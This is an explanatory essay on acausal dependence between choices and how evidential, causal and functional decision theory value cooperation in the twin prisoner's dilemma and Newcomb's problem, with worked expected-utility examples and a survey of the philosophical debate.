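# Acausal dependence between choices and its place in expected-utility decisions about cooperation

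## What does it mean for two choices to depend on each other without either causing the other?

Acausal dependence is a link between two choices that makes one informative about the other, although neither causes the other. If two pupils who have never met do the same sum, they will probably write down the same answer, so a teacher who sees one answer can guess the other. Similarly, two people who think alike, or two machines running the same program, may make the same decision for the same reasons without communicating.

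The subject belongs to decision theory, the study of rational choice. Philosophers have argued since the late 1960s over whether an agent should take such links between choices into account, and the argument bears on cooperation in particular. Suppose Anna can help Ben by giving up something of her own, and Ben, whom she cannot influence, faces the same choice about her. If her helping is a sign that he helps too, she may have a reason to help that she would miss by considering only the effects of her act. An altruist faces the related question of whether to count the good that like-minded people do elsewhere when she works out the expected value of doing her own part.

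### Expected utility

Decision theorists describe an agent by its credences and utilities. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1, and a utility measures how much the agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the agent's credence that the outcome will happen.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* uses the example of a person planning a long walk who wonders whether to carry an umbrella. Suppose her credence in rain is 0.3, and a walk with the umbrella is worth 8 to her whatever the weather, while a walk without it is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it has an expected utility of 8, so she takes it.

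Whether the walker takes her umbrella is not evidence about the weather, so she uses the same 0.3 in both sums. But an agent's credence about some part of the world can depend on which act she imagines performing, even if the act has no effect on that part. It is then unclear which credences belong in the sum.

### The prisoner's dilemma, and the same game between twins

Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation discovered the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, and Albert Tucker named it, as Douglas Hofstadter (1983) recounts in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*. In the usual story, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* retells, a prosecutor makes the same offer to each of two accomplices, who cannot confer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves the time. If both confess, both go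 to prison with early parole, and if both stay silent, they get token sentences. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent. One option dominates another when it is better in every state of the world, as confessing is here.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), David Lewis replaced the prison terms with money. A prisoner who informs on the partner takes $1,000 from a transparent box, while one who stays silent takes nothing, but the partner then receives $1,000,000.

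| | Ben stays silent | Ben informs |
|---|---|---|
| **Anna stays silent** | Anna $1,000,000; Ben $1,000,000 | Anna $0; Ben $1,001,000 |
| **Anna informs** | Anna $1,001,000; Ben $0 | Anna $1,000; Ben $1,000 |

Under these payoffs, Anna's choice determines whether she gets the thousand and whether Ben gets the million. Ben's choice alone determines whether Anna gets a million. Game theorists call staying silent "cooperating" and informing "defecting".

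The twin prisoner's dilemma uses the same payoff table, but the players meet only once and each knows that the other reasons the same way. Ben is still in another room, so Anna can't influence his choice, though her credences about it change. She might put the chance that a stranger stays silent at 0.5 whatever she does, whereas for a twin she might put it at 0.95 if she stays silent and 0.05 if she informs. In the extreme case, Ben is an exact copy of Anna in identical surroundings, and both decide deterministically. Then, as Caspar Oesterheld observes in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), no possible world contains one copy that cooperates and one that defects, so two of the table's four cells are impossible.

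Anna gets $1,000 more by informing, whichever choice Ben has made. Yet twins who stay silent nearly always leave with $1 million each, while twins who inform nearly always leave with $1,000.

### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised a puzzle with the same tension, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Nozick restated it in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974), a guest contribution to the mathematics writer Martin Gardner's column. A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. Box 1 holds $1,000. Box 2 holds $1,000,000 if the being has predicted that the player will take only Box 2, and nothing if it has predicted that she will take both. When the player chooses, the being has already made its prediction and either filled Box 2 or left it empty. Nozick suggests imagining the being as a graduate student from another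 planet who tests a theory of human psychology by measuring the player's brain beforehand.

By expected utility, a player should take only Box 2, because she will then almost certainly get a million dollars, whereas if she takes both boxes she will almost certainly find Box 2 empty and get $1,000. By dominance, she should take both, because doing so brings $1,000 more whether or not the million is in Box 2. Of the first 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the puzzle, 89 were for taking only Box 2, 37 were for taking both, and 22 proposed some way of cheating or rejected the set-up as impossible.

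Nozick and others had noticed that Newcomb's problem resembles the prisoner's dilemma. Steven Brams (1975), in *Newcomb's Problem and Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed that making the payoffs of Newcomb's problem symmetrical gives those of the prisoner's dilemma. Lewis went further and argued that the two are the same problem. To show this, he removed every inessential detail from Newcomb's story.

Lewis first drops the requirement that the prediction come before the choice. All that matters is that the player cannot affect the prediction, which could also be true of one made during or after her choice. He then drops the requirement that anyone make a prediction at all. Nobody has to form a belief about the player, as long as the million depends on the outcome of some process that could support a prediction. The best such process is simulation, in which a replica of the player is put in a replica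 of her situation to see whether it takes the thousand. Finally, Lewis observes that replicas vary in quality, and that the easiest one to find is another person in the same predicament. Anna gets her million if and only if Ben leaves his thousand, and Ben is a rough replica of Anna. Each is therefore a Newcomb player with the other in the predictor's place, which is why Lewis describes the prisoner's dilemma as "two Newcomb problems side by side".

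The argument seems sound for partners who are fairly alike. Lewis himself allows that when they are too different, or apt to choose at random, the considerations no longer conflict and only the form of Newcomb's problem remains. Critics object to the opposite case, in which a prisoner is certain that her partner will match her. She then sees only two possible outcomes, while a prisoner's dilemma needs four, so the likeness that creates the conflict in Newcomb's problem would mean she is not in a prisoner's dilemma. That objection has some force when she is certain. But if Anna is less than certain, she gives at least a little credence to all four outcomes, and Lewis never required a perfect replica.

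### Where the dependence comes from

Correlation in these cases is defined by an agent's credences. Ben's choice depends acausally on Anna's, from her point of view, when her act has no influence on his but her credence that he stays silent differs according to whether she supposes that she stays silent or informs. Observed frequencies can be a poor guide to this dependence. Oesterheld points out that two similar agents who repeatedly make the same decision show no correlation in the resulting data, because nothing in the data varies. Someone who had not yet seen either decision would still be right to infer one from the other.

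A rough test of whether Anna's choice causes Ben's is to imagine that somebody seizes her hand at the last moment and forces her to press the other button. If Ben would have chosen the same anyway, her choice does not cause his. Separate cells guarantee this result because they prevent the prisoners from influencing each other, but *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* points out that isolation does not remove the correlation between their choices. That correlation can arise from a common cause, from prediction, or from shared reasoning.

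Two choices can be correlated because they share a cause. Suppose two sisters grow up in a household that values keeping promises, and years later, in different cities, each has to decide whether to keep an inconvenient one. Their decisions correlate because the same upbringing shaped both, though neither decision affects the other. Hofstadter gives a larger-scale example in a June 1983 essay, reprinted in *Metamagical Themas* (1985), in which a county in New Hampshire and a county in California have voted very similarly over many national elections. Similar electorates under similar pressures would be enough to explain this, so nobody would conclude that one county had been influencing the other.

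In Newcomb's problem, the player's choice correlates with whether the predictor filled Box 2. The state of her brain when the predictor measures it causes both the prediction and her later choice, but her choice does not cause the prediction. The correlation again comes from a common cause, though here the predictor deliberately tracks the player and can keep its predictions closely matched to choices across many cases.

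The timing of a choice affects whether the dependence is causal. Oesterheld imagines a person who learns that a powerful being will copy her overnight and make the copies play a cooperation game the next day. If she can bind herself tonight to cooperate, she causes every copy to cooperate, in the ordinary sense of "cause". By morning the copies already exist, so she can no longer cause them to cooperate, and the dependence between her choice and theirs is acausal.

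Hofstadter describes a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who each divide 507 by 13 and get 39. Their answers correlate, but the girl's calculation doesn't affect the boy's. Nor does the match require a shared teacher or common past, since the division has one right answer and each child worked it out. Hofstadter then pictures a pile of sealed envelopes holding other people's answers. Someone about to seal a sheet with "49" on it checks her working, finds the mistake and writes "39". She now expects to find 39 in the other envelopes too, although her correction hasn't changed their contents.

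Actual cases mix these sources. An exact copy shares the original's past up to the moment of copying and also goes through the same reasoning. A predictor that works by simulation runs the player's reasoning itself. The sources still differ in what an agent can do about them. The sister who notices how her upbringing inclines her may set that inclination aside and think the matter through afresh, but rethinking 507 divided by 13 can't lead anyone to a different correct answer.

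### Superrationality

Hofstadter based a method of choosing on the comparison with arithmetic. Suppose several people face the same symmetrical problem and each will decide by reasoning alone. If reasoning leads to an answer, it leads all of them to the same one. Either all of them will cooperate or all will defect, so each should decide by comparing those two results. In his two-player game, each player gets $3 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If they choose differently, the defector gets $5 and the cooperator gets nothing. On this reasoning, they won't choose differently, so neither can get the $5, and each should cooperate because $3 is better than $1.

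Hofstadter called people who reason in this way superrational. His definition is recursive because a superrational player is one who takes into account, when deciding, that she belongs to a group of superrational players. The players must be rational, and each must also rely on the others being rational, on their relying on everyone else being rational, and so on. Hofstadter thinks this regress ends in a single step, once everyone sees that the situation is symmetrical.

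Such players share a method, which need not lead them all to the same act. In another of his puzzles, twenty people may each send a telegram, and a sender wins a billion dollars only if nobody else sends one. If all twenty do the same thing, nobody wins. The superrational solution is for each to roll a twenty-sided die and send a telegram only if it lands on one chosen face, which gives a chance of about 38 percent that exactly one arrives. Randomizing does not help in the prisoner's dilemma. If both players cooperate with probability *p*, each can expect 1 + 3*p* − *p*² dollars, which rises until *p* reaches 1.

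Anatol Rapoport, a game theorist, sketched the argument in 1966, before it had its name, but did not press it. Lawrence Davis defended a version in 1977, the "argument from symmetry". According to *Common Knowledge and Davis's Argument from Symmetry in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), it aims to show that under certain conditions reason requires cooperation in a single game. Oesterheld also finds the basic argument in section 10 of Horgan's *Counterfactuals and Newcomb's problem* (1981). Davis considered partners who are alike because both are rational. Lewis added that they might equally be alike because they share the same kinds of irrationality. Oesterheld, too, prefers to argue from similar ways of deciding, since outside a thought experiment there is usually no authority to certify that everyone is rational.

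A reader can grant that all the players will answer alike and still doubt Hofstadter's next step, the conclusion that they should cooperate. Perhaps they will all reason that they should defect, and all end up worse off. To get to cooperation, a player has to base the choice on the fact that everyone will choose alike.

Intuitions about whether such dependence is a reason to act differ sharply from case to case. Nozick describes a man who may have inherited a gene that causes both a fatal disease and a bent for scholarship. The man would be happier as an academic, but he goes into professional baseball because that choice would be a sign that he lacks the gene. Nozick calls this reasoning "perfectly wild", since the man's parentage was settled long ago. Leslie (1991) considers an agent with a perfect double in another half of the universe. If the agent throws a stone, the double throws one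 too. Leslie calls this "quasi-causing" and holds that it is just as good as real causing for guaranteeing that things get done. In both cases, the agent's choice is informative about facts the agent cannot influence. Nozick warned against settling a hard case by analogy with an easy one, since whatever makes one hard and the other easy may also be a reason to decide them differently.

Lewis thought such cases were common outside thought experiments. He wrote that prisoner's dilemmas are "deplorably common in real life" and that even a poor replica may have some predictive power. Oesterheld accepts the argument for cooperating with close copies but doubts that it often applies between people on Earth. They usually have other evidence about what their neighbours will do, and a person's own choice adds little to it.

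## How do causal and evidential decision theory value the same cooperative choice?

When an act is evidence about something the agent cannot influence, an expected-utility calculation could use either of two credences. Evidential decision theory (EDT) uses the agent's credence in an outcome given that she performs the act, while causal decision theory (CDT) uses her credence that the outcome would follow if she performed it. These credences are equal for the walker with the umbrella, but for Anna, whose twin Ben is choosing in another room, they differ enough that the two theories recommend different choices.

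### The two formulas

Both theories use an expected-utility sum. Only the probability differs, as in the versions that *Evidence, Causality, and Collective Action* uses:

EDT: value of *A* = Σ V(*W*) × P(*W* | *A*)

CDT: value of *A* = Σ V(*W*) × P(*A* □→ *W*)

*A* is an act, such as staying silent. *W* is a possible world, a complete way things could turn out, and V(*W*) is its value to the agent. Σ is the sum over all possible worlds, and P gives the agent's credences. P(*W* | *A*) is her credence in *W* given *A*, which is her credence in both together divided by her credence in *A*. P(*A* □→ *W*) is her credence that *W* would come about if she did *A*. Under either theory, an act is rational when no alternative has a higher value.

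The bar and the arrow correspond to two ways of supposing something. *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, a textbook chapter, illustrates them with the German nuclear programme of the Second World War. If Germany did have nuclear weapons in 1944, something must have stopped Hitler from using them, perhaps sabotage, since we know he never did. But if Germany had built them, Hitler would probably have used them. In the first case, we add the existence of the weapons to everything else we know and adjust our other beliefs to fit, including beliefs about the past. In the second, we leave the earlier past alone, change one event and work out what follows.

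Causal decision theorists usually interpret the arrow so that the past is held fixed. As Kment explains in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, they consider the worlds where the agent performs the act that are otherwise most like the actual world, and these match the actual world until the act or shortly before it. Ben's choice and its causes are therefore the same whether they suppose that Anna informs or stays silent.

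*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023) also puts the contrast in statistical terms. An evidentialist conditions on her act as if she had observed it, while a causalist treats the act as an outside intervention that cuts it off from its own causes. A researcher could estimate the probabilities for EDT by watching similar agents choose and recording how they fared, but estimating those for CDT would require assigning acts at random, in a way that no predictor could foresee.

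### The twin prisoner's dilemma under each theory

Let *q* be Anna's credence that Ben stays silent. Since she cannot influence him, a causalist uses the same *q* for both options. With Lewis's payoffs, the sums are:

- Staying silent: 1,000,000*q* + 0 × (1 − *q*) = 1,000,000*q*
- Informing: 1,001,000*q* + 1,000(1 − *q*) = 1,000,000*q* + 1,000

Informing is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so a causalist informs whether she is almost sure that Ben will stay silent or almost sure that he won't.

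An evidentialist can't use a single *q*, because her credence about Ben changes with the act she supposes. Let *c* be the probability that the two choose alike, and assume that it is the same whichever act she performs. Then the sums are:

- Staying silent: 1,000,000*c* + 0 × (1 − *c*) = 1,000,000*c*
- Informing: 1,000*c* + 1,001,000(1 − *c*) = 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*c*

Staying silent is better when 1,000,000*c* > 1,001,000 − 1,000,000*c*. Adding 1,000,000*c* to both sides gives 2,000,000*c* > 1,001,000, so *c* must exceed 0.5005.

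| Probability *c* that they choose alike | Staying silent, by EDT | Informing, by EDT |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 0.5005 | $500,500 | $500,500 |
| 0.6 | $600,000 | $401,000 |
| 0.95 | $950,000 | $51,000 |

At *c* = 0.5 Anna's choice carries no information about Ben's, and the two theories agree. The break-even point is only slightly above 0.5 because the thousand dollars she would give up is so small compared with the million. When the payoffs are less lopsided, EDT recommends cooperating only if the choices are more strongly linked. In the textbook chapter's version, two prisoners get five years each if both confess and one year each if both stay silent. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves eight years. The same algebra now gives a break-even point of two thirds. A prisoner who is 80 percent confident that her partner will match her can expect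 4 years if she confesses and 2.4 if she stays silent, so by EDT she should stay silent. By CDT she should confess, because that saves her three years if her partner confesses and one year if her partner doesn't.

All these calculations assume that Anna cares only about her own outcome. If she valued Ben's money as much as her own, she should stay silent under CDT as well, because her silence causes Ben to receive a million dollars and costs her a thousand.

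### What an evidentialist believes about her twin

An evidentialist who stays silent does so because her silence would be good news about Ben, since it raises her credence that he stays silent too. She accepts that she has no influence on his choice and that, whatever he chooses, she would end up $1,000 richer by informing. EDT ranks acts by how good it would be to learn that one had performed them, which MacDermott and colleagues sum up as choosing the action with the best "news value".

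Economists sometimes dismiss cooperation on these grounds as magical thinking, the false belief that one player's act can affect the other's. Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, reply that two choices may share a cause, so it is a fallacy to infer that they are uncorrelated just because neither influences the other. A player can therefore treat her own choice as evidence about her partner's without any false belief about causation.

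Anna's choice gives her evidence about Ben's only while she doesn't know what he does. If she could see through a window that he had stayed silent, she would learn nothing more about him from her own choice, and she should inform on him according to EDT. Likewise, MacDermott and colleagues find that in a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, an agent should take both under either EDT or CDT.

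Causalists object that the aim of a choice is to bring about good outcomes, not to receive good news. Evidentialists can answer with Richard Jeffrey's theory of desirability. His book *The Logic of Decision* is the classic statement of their view. On that theory, the desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by how likely each is given the proposition. The EDT value of Anna's staying silent is therefore the desirability of the proposition that she stays silent. As the textbook chapter points out, causalists have to say that a rational agent sometimes picks the less desirable of two acts. They accept this, and the arguments about dominance are meant to justify it.

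### Dominance and the fixed past

Informing dominates staying silent because it pays $1,000 more in both possible states of the world. Many philosophers consider this decisive. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the first well-known version of CDT in terms of counterfactuals in 1978, and Lewis gave his own in *Causal decision theory* (1981). He granted that the older noncausal theory was simpler but held that it sometimes gives the wrong answer. James Joyce defended another version in 1999. On all these versions, Anna should inform.

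But dominance reasoning works only when the states being considered are independent of the choice. In the textbook chapter's example, a student reasons that she will either pass her exam or fail it, that she would have more fun in either case by not studying, and that she should therefore not study. Her mistake is to treat passing as independent of studying. She is 90 percent confident of passing if she studies and 20 percent if she doesn't. In the example, studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6.

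Both sides agree that dominance reasoning applies only when the states are independent of the acts, but they disagree about the kind of independence. Causalists require only that the act not influence the state, and Anna's act does not influence Ben's choice. Evidentialists require that the act provide no evidence about the state, and Anna's act is evidence about Ben's. An evidentialist can therefore accept the dominance principle and deny that it applies here, so causalists need a further argument that causal independence is enough.

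One such argument, which goes back to Nozick, appeals to a better-informed friend. Suppose this friend knows what Ben has chosen and wants Anna to get as much money as possible. Whichever choice Ben has made, the friend would advise Anna to inform, and Anna knows this without being told. If she stays silent, she acts against that advice and against what she herself would do if she knew Ben's choice.

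An evidentialist has to accept this consequence, which oddly implies that she would rather not learn the facts. The textbook chapter notes that in Newcomb's problem, a follower of EDT would pay £500 to keep the contents of the closed box hidden from her until she has chosen. This seems the most uncomfortable point for EDT, because the information is accurate and bears directly on her choice.

Causalists face a similar problem over the fixed past. Arif Ahmed devised a bet for an agent who is highly confident that determinism is true. In Kment's simplified version, she is certain of it. The bet is on the proposition that yesterday's state of the universe, together with the laws of nature, guarantees that she will not raise her arm. If she raises her arm, she wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. If she keeps her arm down, she wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if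 it is false. She cannot influence yesterday's universe or the laws, and raising her arm is $9 better in either case, so the usual version of CDT tells her to raise it. But if she does, the proposition is false and she is certain to lose $1, whereas she would be certain to win $1 by keeping her arm down.

Ahmed's bet has the same form as the twin prisoner's dilemma. One option is better in every state, the agent can't influence the states, and the states in which that option does well never occur when the agent chooses it. Some causal decision theorists respond by supposing that if the agent had acted differently, the distant past would have been slightly different, so that the laws of nature still held without exception. Kment shows that this response handles Ahmed's bet but fails on a similar one.

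Kment's own solution is a hybrid. An agent should assess her options by EDT on the assumption that facts beyond her influence determine what she does, and by CDT on the assumption that they do not. She then averages the two assessments, weighted by her credence in each assumption. The proposal gives up the general dominance principle. Under this proposal, if Anna and Ben are exact copies and Anna is sure that they both decide deterministically, she should stay silent. If she is sure that nothing beyond her influence determines her choice, she should inform. Whether she should cooperate thus depends on her beliefs about determinism, which evidentialists and orthodox causalists both consider irrelevant.

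### "Why ain'cha rich?"

Evidentialists often defend their theory by arguing that its followers end up better off than causalists, as Ahmed did in 2014 and Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden did in 2016. In Newcomb's problem, followers of EDT tend to leave with a million dollars and followers of CDT with a thousand. Pairs of twins who follow EDT also tend to do better in the prisoner's dilemma than pairs who follow CDT.

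Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981), replied that causalists never had any choice about whether to have a million, because their closed box was already empty when they chose. Following Gibbard and Harper, he concluded that someone who predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality will make irrational people rich. The textbook chapter compares this to a choice between two buttons, marked "dark" and "blonde". Whoever presses the button matching her own hair gets a million if she is blonde and a thousand if she is dark. Nearly everyone who presses "blonde" leaves rich, but dark-haired players were not foolish to press "dark", since the million was never available to them.

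Lewis conceded that this reply would not move an evidentialist. He tried to show that a predictor could reward irrationality, whatever rationality turns out to be. Suppose the predictor announces that he will leave the million only for players he expects to choose irrationally by the standard of EDT. He cannot carry out this policy, because once a player knows that a choice is a sign of the million, that choice is rational by EDT. An evidentialist can therefore never foresee that what she considers irrational will be richly rewarded. She can consistently treat foreseeable poverty as a sign of error, and the causalist can consistently refuse to, so Lewis called the result a standoff.

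Gallow (2019), in *Riches and Rationality*, examines which comparisons of wealth are fair through a debate between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes two. Their predictor is 90 percent reliable and the visible box holds $10,000, so one-boxers make $900,000 on average and two-boxers $110,000. Chloe reminds Erica of another contestant, Fred, who saw $100 in one transparent cup and $10 in another and took only the $100. Fred did better than Erica, whose cup for the larger prize was empty, but he still chose badly. Erica agrees that wealth alone can't be the test and proposes comparing only people who face the same choice, with the same options, evidence, probabilities and values. She and Fred faced different choices because they saw different sums in the cups, but she and Chloe faced the same choice between the boxes, and taking one box earns more over many repetitions.

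Chloe answers that the two long runs offer unequal opportunities, because the closed box usually contains a million in Erica's and usually doesn't in Chloe's. Erica says that she makes those opportunities for herself by taking one box. Chloe replies that the predictor could make every prediction before the first round, in which case nothing either of them did later would change which long run she was in. Chloe wants to compare different choices within the same long run, where taking two boxes always yields $10,000 more. She concludes that an agent's rationality should be judged by how much wealth she creates from the opportunities she has.

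The same disagreement arises in the twins' case. With the same partner, a causalist always gets $1,000 more than an evidentialist. The evidentialist's average is higher only because she is paired more often with a silent partner, and the two sides disagree about whether she deserves credit for that. Lewis's reply is slightly harder to defend here than in Newcomb's problem, where a third party determines the opportunities. Two causalist twins withhold the million from each other, so together they cause their own poor result, although neither could have improved her own share by acting differently.

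How much better results support a theory also depends on the range of cases they come from. Weatherson (2024), in *Why ain't evidentialists rich?*, observes that for almost any two theories there are cases where one does better on average, and describes a sequence of choices in which followers of EDT predictably do worse than followers of CDT. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, defends the reply about unequal opportunities and then turns a new version of the argument against EDT. Adam Elga concludes in the dialogue *Newcomb University* that each theory is intuitively compelling in some cases, and that whichever side is right will have to explain why the other side's intuitions mislead. That seems a fair verdict on arguments from wealth, which show that CDT does worse in the twin prisoner's dilemma but can't refute it by themselves.

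### Spohn's causal case for cooperation

Wolfgang Spohn took the two-box side from 1976 and accepted Lewis's reply, but later decided that it "must be poor rationality that complains about the reward for irrationality". In *Reversing 30 years of discussion* (2012), Spohn argues that a causalist can take one box. The usual causal model includes the agent's act and its effects but leaves out what caused the act. Spohn adds the agent's decision, a state of beliefs, desires and intentions that precedes and causes the act. A decision may have effects besides the act, and a causalist should count those too.

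In Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, a scientist offers a woman $10,000 if a brain scan at midnight shows that she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day. The toxin would make her ill for a few hours, and she gets the money whether or not she then drinks it. If she is a standard causalist, she won't drink at noon, because drinking would then only make her ill. She can foresee this, so she can't form the intention. In Spohn's model, she evaluates the decision itself. Deciding before midnight to drink causes both the payment and the drinking, and the payment far outweighs the illness. She should therefore decide to drink, and at noon she should do so without reconsidering.

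Newcomb's problem has the same structure if the player's decision to take one box causes both the prediction and her act. All the causal arrows then run forwards in time, and the decision is worth making for its effects. But the player seems to decide only when she is standing in front of the boxes, after the prediction. Spohn suggests that she may have been committed to one box all along and discovers this by deliberating, much as people have beliefs they have never reflected on. He admits that this sounds strange and may be the weak part of his account. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, objects that people can reconsider a view they held before and reach a quite different conclusion.

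*Dependency Equilibria* (Spohn 2007) introduced a new solution concept for the prisoner's dilemma. In a Nash equilibrium, the standard concept in game theory, the players choose independently, and each does as well as possible given what the other does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium when the game is played once. In a dependency equilibrium, the players' choices may be correlated, and each player does as well as possible given what her own choice indicates about the other's. Mutual cooperation is then an equilibrium, and no other dependency equilibrium is better for either player. Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, so rational players may cooperate but don't have to.

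A causalist can rely on the correlation only if it has a causal explanation. Spohn and colleagues point to the criminals' long career together, during which each has influenced how the other thinks. This shared history can be a common cause of both choices without either choice influencing the other. It explains why the choices match, but it is less clear that it gives Anna a causal reason to stay silent once she is in her cell. Spohn says that players are free to break the link between them and defect. In her cell, Anna can no longer influence Ben, and informing is still worth $1,000 more in the ordinary causal calculation. Spohn's answer must be that an agent who has really decided does not redo the calculation. His account therefore makes a better case for forming a commitment while it can still affect one's partner than for cooperating with a twin one has never met.

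### Where philosophers stand

In the most recent PhilPapers survey, from 2020, 1,071 philosophers answered a question about Newcomb's problem. According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39 percent of them accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes, 31 percent favoured one box and 31 percent gave some other answer. Another 714 skipped the question or did not know the problem well enough. Specialists were much less divided, with 73 percent of 48 decision theorists favouring two boxes and 21 percent one, according to *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Gardner's correspondents in the 1970s had favoured one box by more than two to one. The survey did not ask about twins, but anyone who accepts Lewis's argument that the problems are the same should treat both the same way.

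Neal blames the lack of consensus on unrealistic examples. EDT and CDT conflict even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance, and Neal describes how such a predictor could be built with present-day methods, using statistical patterns among participants. Neal expects readers to find it obvious that they should take both boxes in such cases. Neal argues that, by the same reasoning, one should defect in the prisoner's dilemma, assuming, as usual, that players care only about their own payoffs.

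Neal treats near-perfect prediction differently because it would require simulating the player's thoughts. The player could not then tell whether she was real or simulated, and the simulated player's choice determines what goes into the box. CDT therefore recommends taking one box. This argument does not make the two theories agree in the case of twins with selfish aims. A player who is unsure whether she is Anna or Ben still knows that informing gets her $1,000 more, and that the million dollars from her silence would go to the other player.

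Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains instead that philosophers say one theory does better than another without defining "better". Joyce, for example, wrote of Newcomb's problem, "I'm convinced that causal decision theory has it right here", and Sjölander finds no formal standard behind the remark. The paper proposes judging a decision theory by how people would fare if it were imposed on a whole population, perhaps through education. Sjölander shows that, under certain assumptions, the best theory by this measure is a new one, in which agents choose the act under which they estimate that they personally would fare best.

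A defined standard is better than slogans about riches, but it can't be neutral between causal and evidential decision theory in the twins' case. A teacher who converted both Anna and Ben to evidential decision theory would cause both to stay silent, and a causalist could agree that this made them richer, but Anna, alone in her cell, can change only her own choice.

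## Can a choice fix what other runs of the same reasoning will decide?

If Anna and Ben reason in the same way, one procedure produces both their decisions, just as one rule of division gives 39 to both the schoolgirl in New Hampshire and the schoolboy in California. According to functional decision theory (FDT), Anna should choose as if she were deciding that procedure's output everywhere it runs, including in Ben's head.

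*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) sets out a theory, FDT, that builds on Yudkowsky's earlier timeless decision theory and Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. An FDT agent asks which output of her decision procedure would lead to the best outcome, whereas a causal decision theorist asks which physical act would.

### A node for the decision procedure

FDT uses causal graphs, diagrams with a node for each thing that could vary and an arrow from each cause to its effects. An ordinary causal graph leaves out the link between the two schoolchildren's answers. Altair's *A Comparison of Decision Algorithms on Newcomblike Problems* (2013) illustrates this omission with two ancient calculators. Mayan engineers build one from cords and pegs, Chinese mapmakers build the other from an abacus, and both groups enter 758,439 × 990,452.

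Someone who hasn't worked out the product might give a credence of 0.5 that its third digit is even. If she then reads an odd third digit off the Chinese machine, she should be almost certain that the Mayan machine shows an odd one too. But no causal arrow connects the machines, so a purely causal graph leaves her credence about the Mayan machine at 0.5. Adding a common cause doesn't help, because once she knows how both machines work, she learns nothing more from their history about what they will display. Altair follows Yudkowsky in adding a logical node for the product itself, with an arrow to each display. The node represents her uncertainty about a result that arithmetic already fixes.

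FDT treats the agent's own decision as a result of the same kind. Its method has four steps:

1. Draw a graph of the situation that includes a node for the output of the agent's decision procedure, given her beliefs, her aims and what she has observed.
2. Draw an arrow from that node to everything that depends on the output. This includes her own act, the act of anyone who runs the same procedure, and the prediction of anyone who models it accurately.
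3. Set the node to each possible output in turn, change whatever lies downstream, and leave the rest of the graph alone.
4. Choose the output with the highest expected utility.

A causalist can follow the same routine but set the node for the physical act instead. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, the causalist's graph has arrows from the twins' shared background to Anna's act and to Ben's. To suppose that Anna informs, the causalist cuts the arrows leading into Anna's act and sets it to "inform". No arrow runs from Anna's act to Ben's, so informing comes out $1,000 ahead in the causalist's calculation.

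In the FDT graph, both acts depend on one node. If Anna sets it to "stay silent", both twins stay silent and she gets $1,000,000. If she sets it to "inform", both inform and she gets $1,000. She therefore stays silent, without believing that any signal passes between the cells.

MacDermott and colleagues show that the two graphs correspond to different interventions. In their version, the twins are programs with identical source code, which a computer has to compile before running. Tampering with one compiled copy changes only what that copy does, as in the causalist's graph. If the code compiled differently everywhere, both twins would act differently, as in the FDT graph.

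Yudkowsky and Soares use this to answer the dominance argument. They argue that, for twins, changing Anna's choice while holding Ben's fixed is like imagining that a working calculator shows the wrong sum while arithmetic stays the same. This won't persuade a causalist, who holds Ben's choice fixed because Anna can't influence it.

The link need not be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, consider an opponent who does the same as the agent 80 percent of the time and the opposite otherwise. The graph then needs a second arrow, from a random event to the opponent's act. With Lewis's payoffs, staying silent is worth $800,000 and informing $201,000, the same as under EDT. The two theories differ when the agent has already learned something about the other side's move.

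### After the agent has seen the other's move

Suppose both boxes in Newcomb's problem are transparent, and the player can see a thousand dollars in Box 1 and a million in Box 2. The predictor, which is right 99 percent of the time, filled Box 2 only if it predicted that she would leave the thousand dollars behind on seeing both boxes full. Because she can already see the million, EDT recommends taking both boxes, as CDT does. FDT recommends taking only Box 2.

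An FDT agent compares two options for what to do if she sees two full boxes. We assume she would take the thousand if she found Box 2 empty.

- Taking only Box 2: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010
- Taking both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

Both sums include cases in which Box 2 is empty, although she can see that it is full. An agent who chooses this way is updateless. She picks the policy that looked best before she had her present information. A policy is a rule that assigns an act to each thing she might observe, so her observation still determines which act she carries out.

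Ben could take the predictor's place. Suppose he moves first, knows that Anna will see his choice, and stays silent only if he expects her to respond with silence. If Anna follows EDT, she will inform after seeing him stay silent, so Ben informs too if he can foresee this. If she follows FDT, she stays silent and so does he. FDT leads to this result only if his choice depends on how she would respond. If Ben doesn't know that she can see his choice, FDT seems to give her no reason to pass up the thousand.

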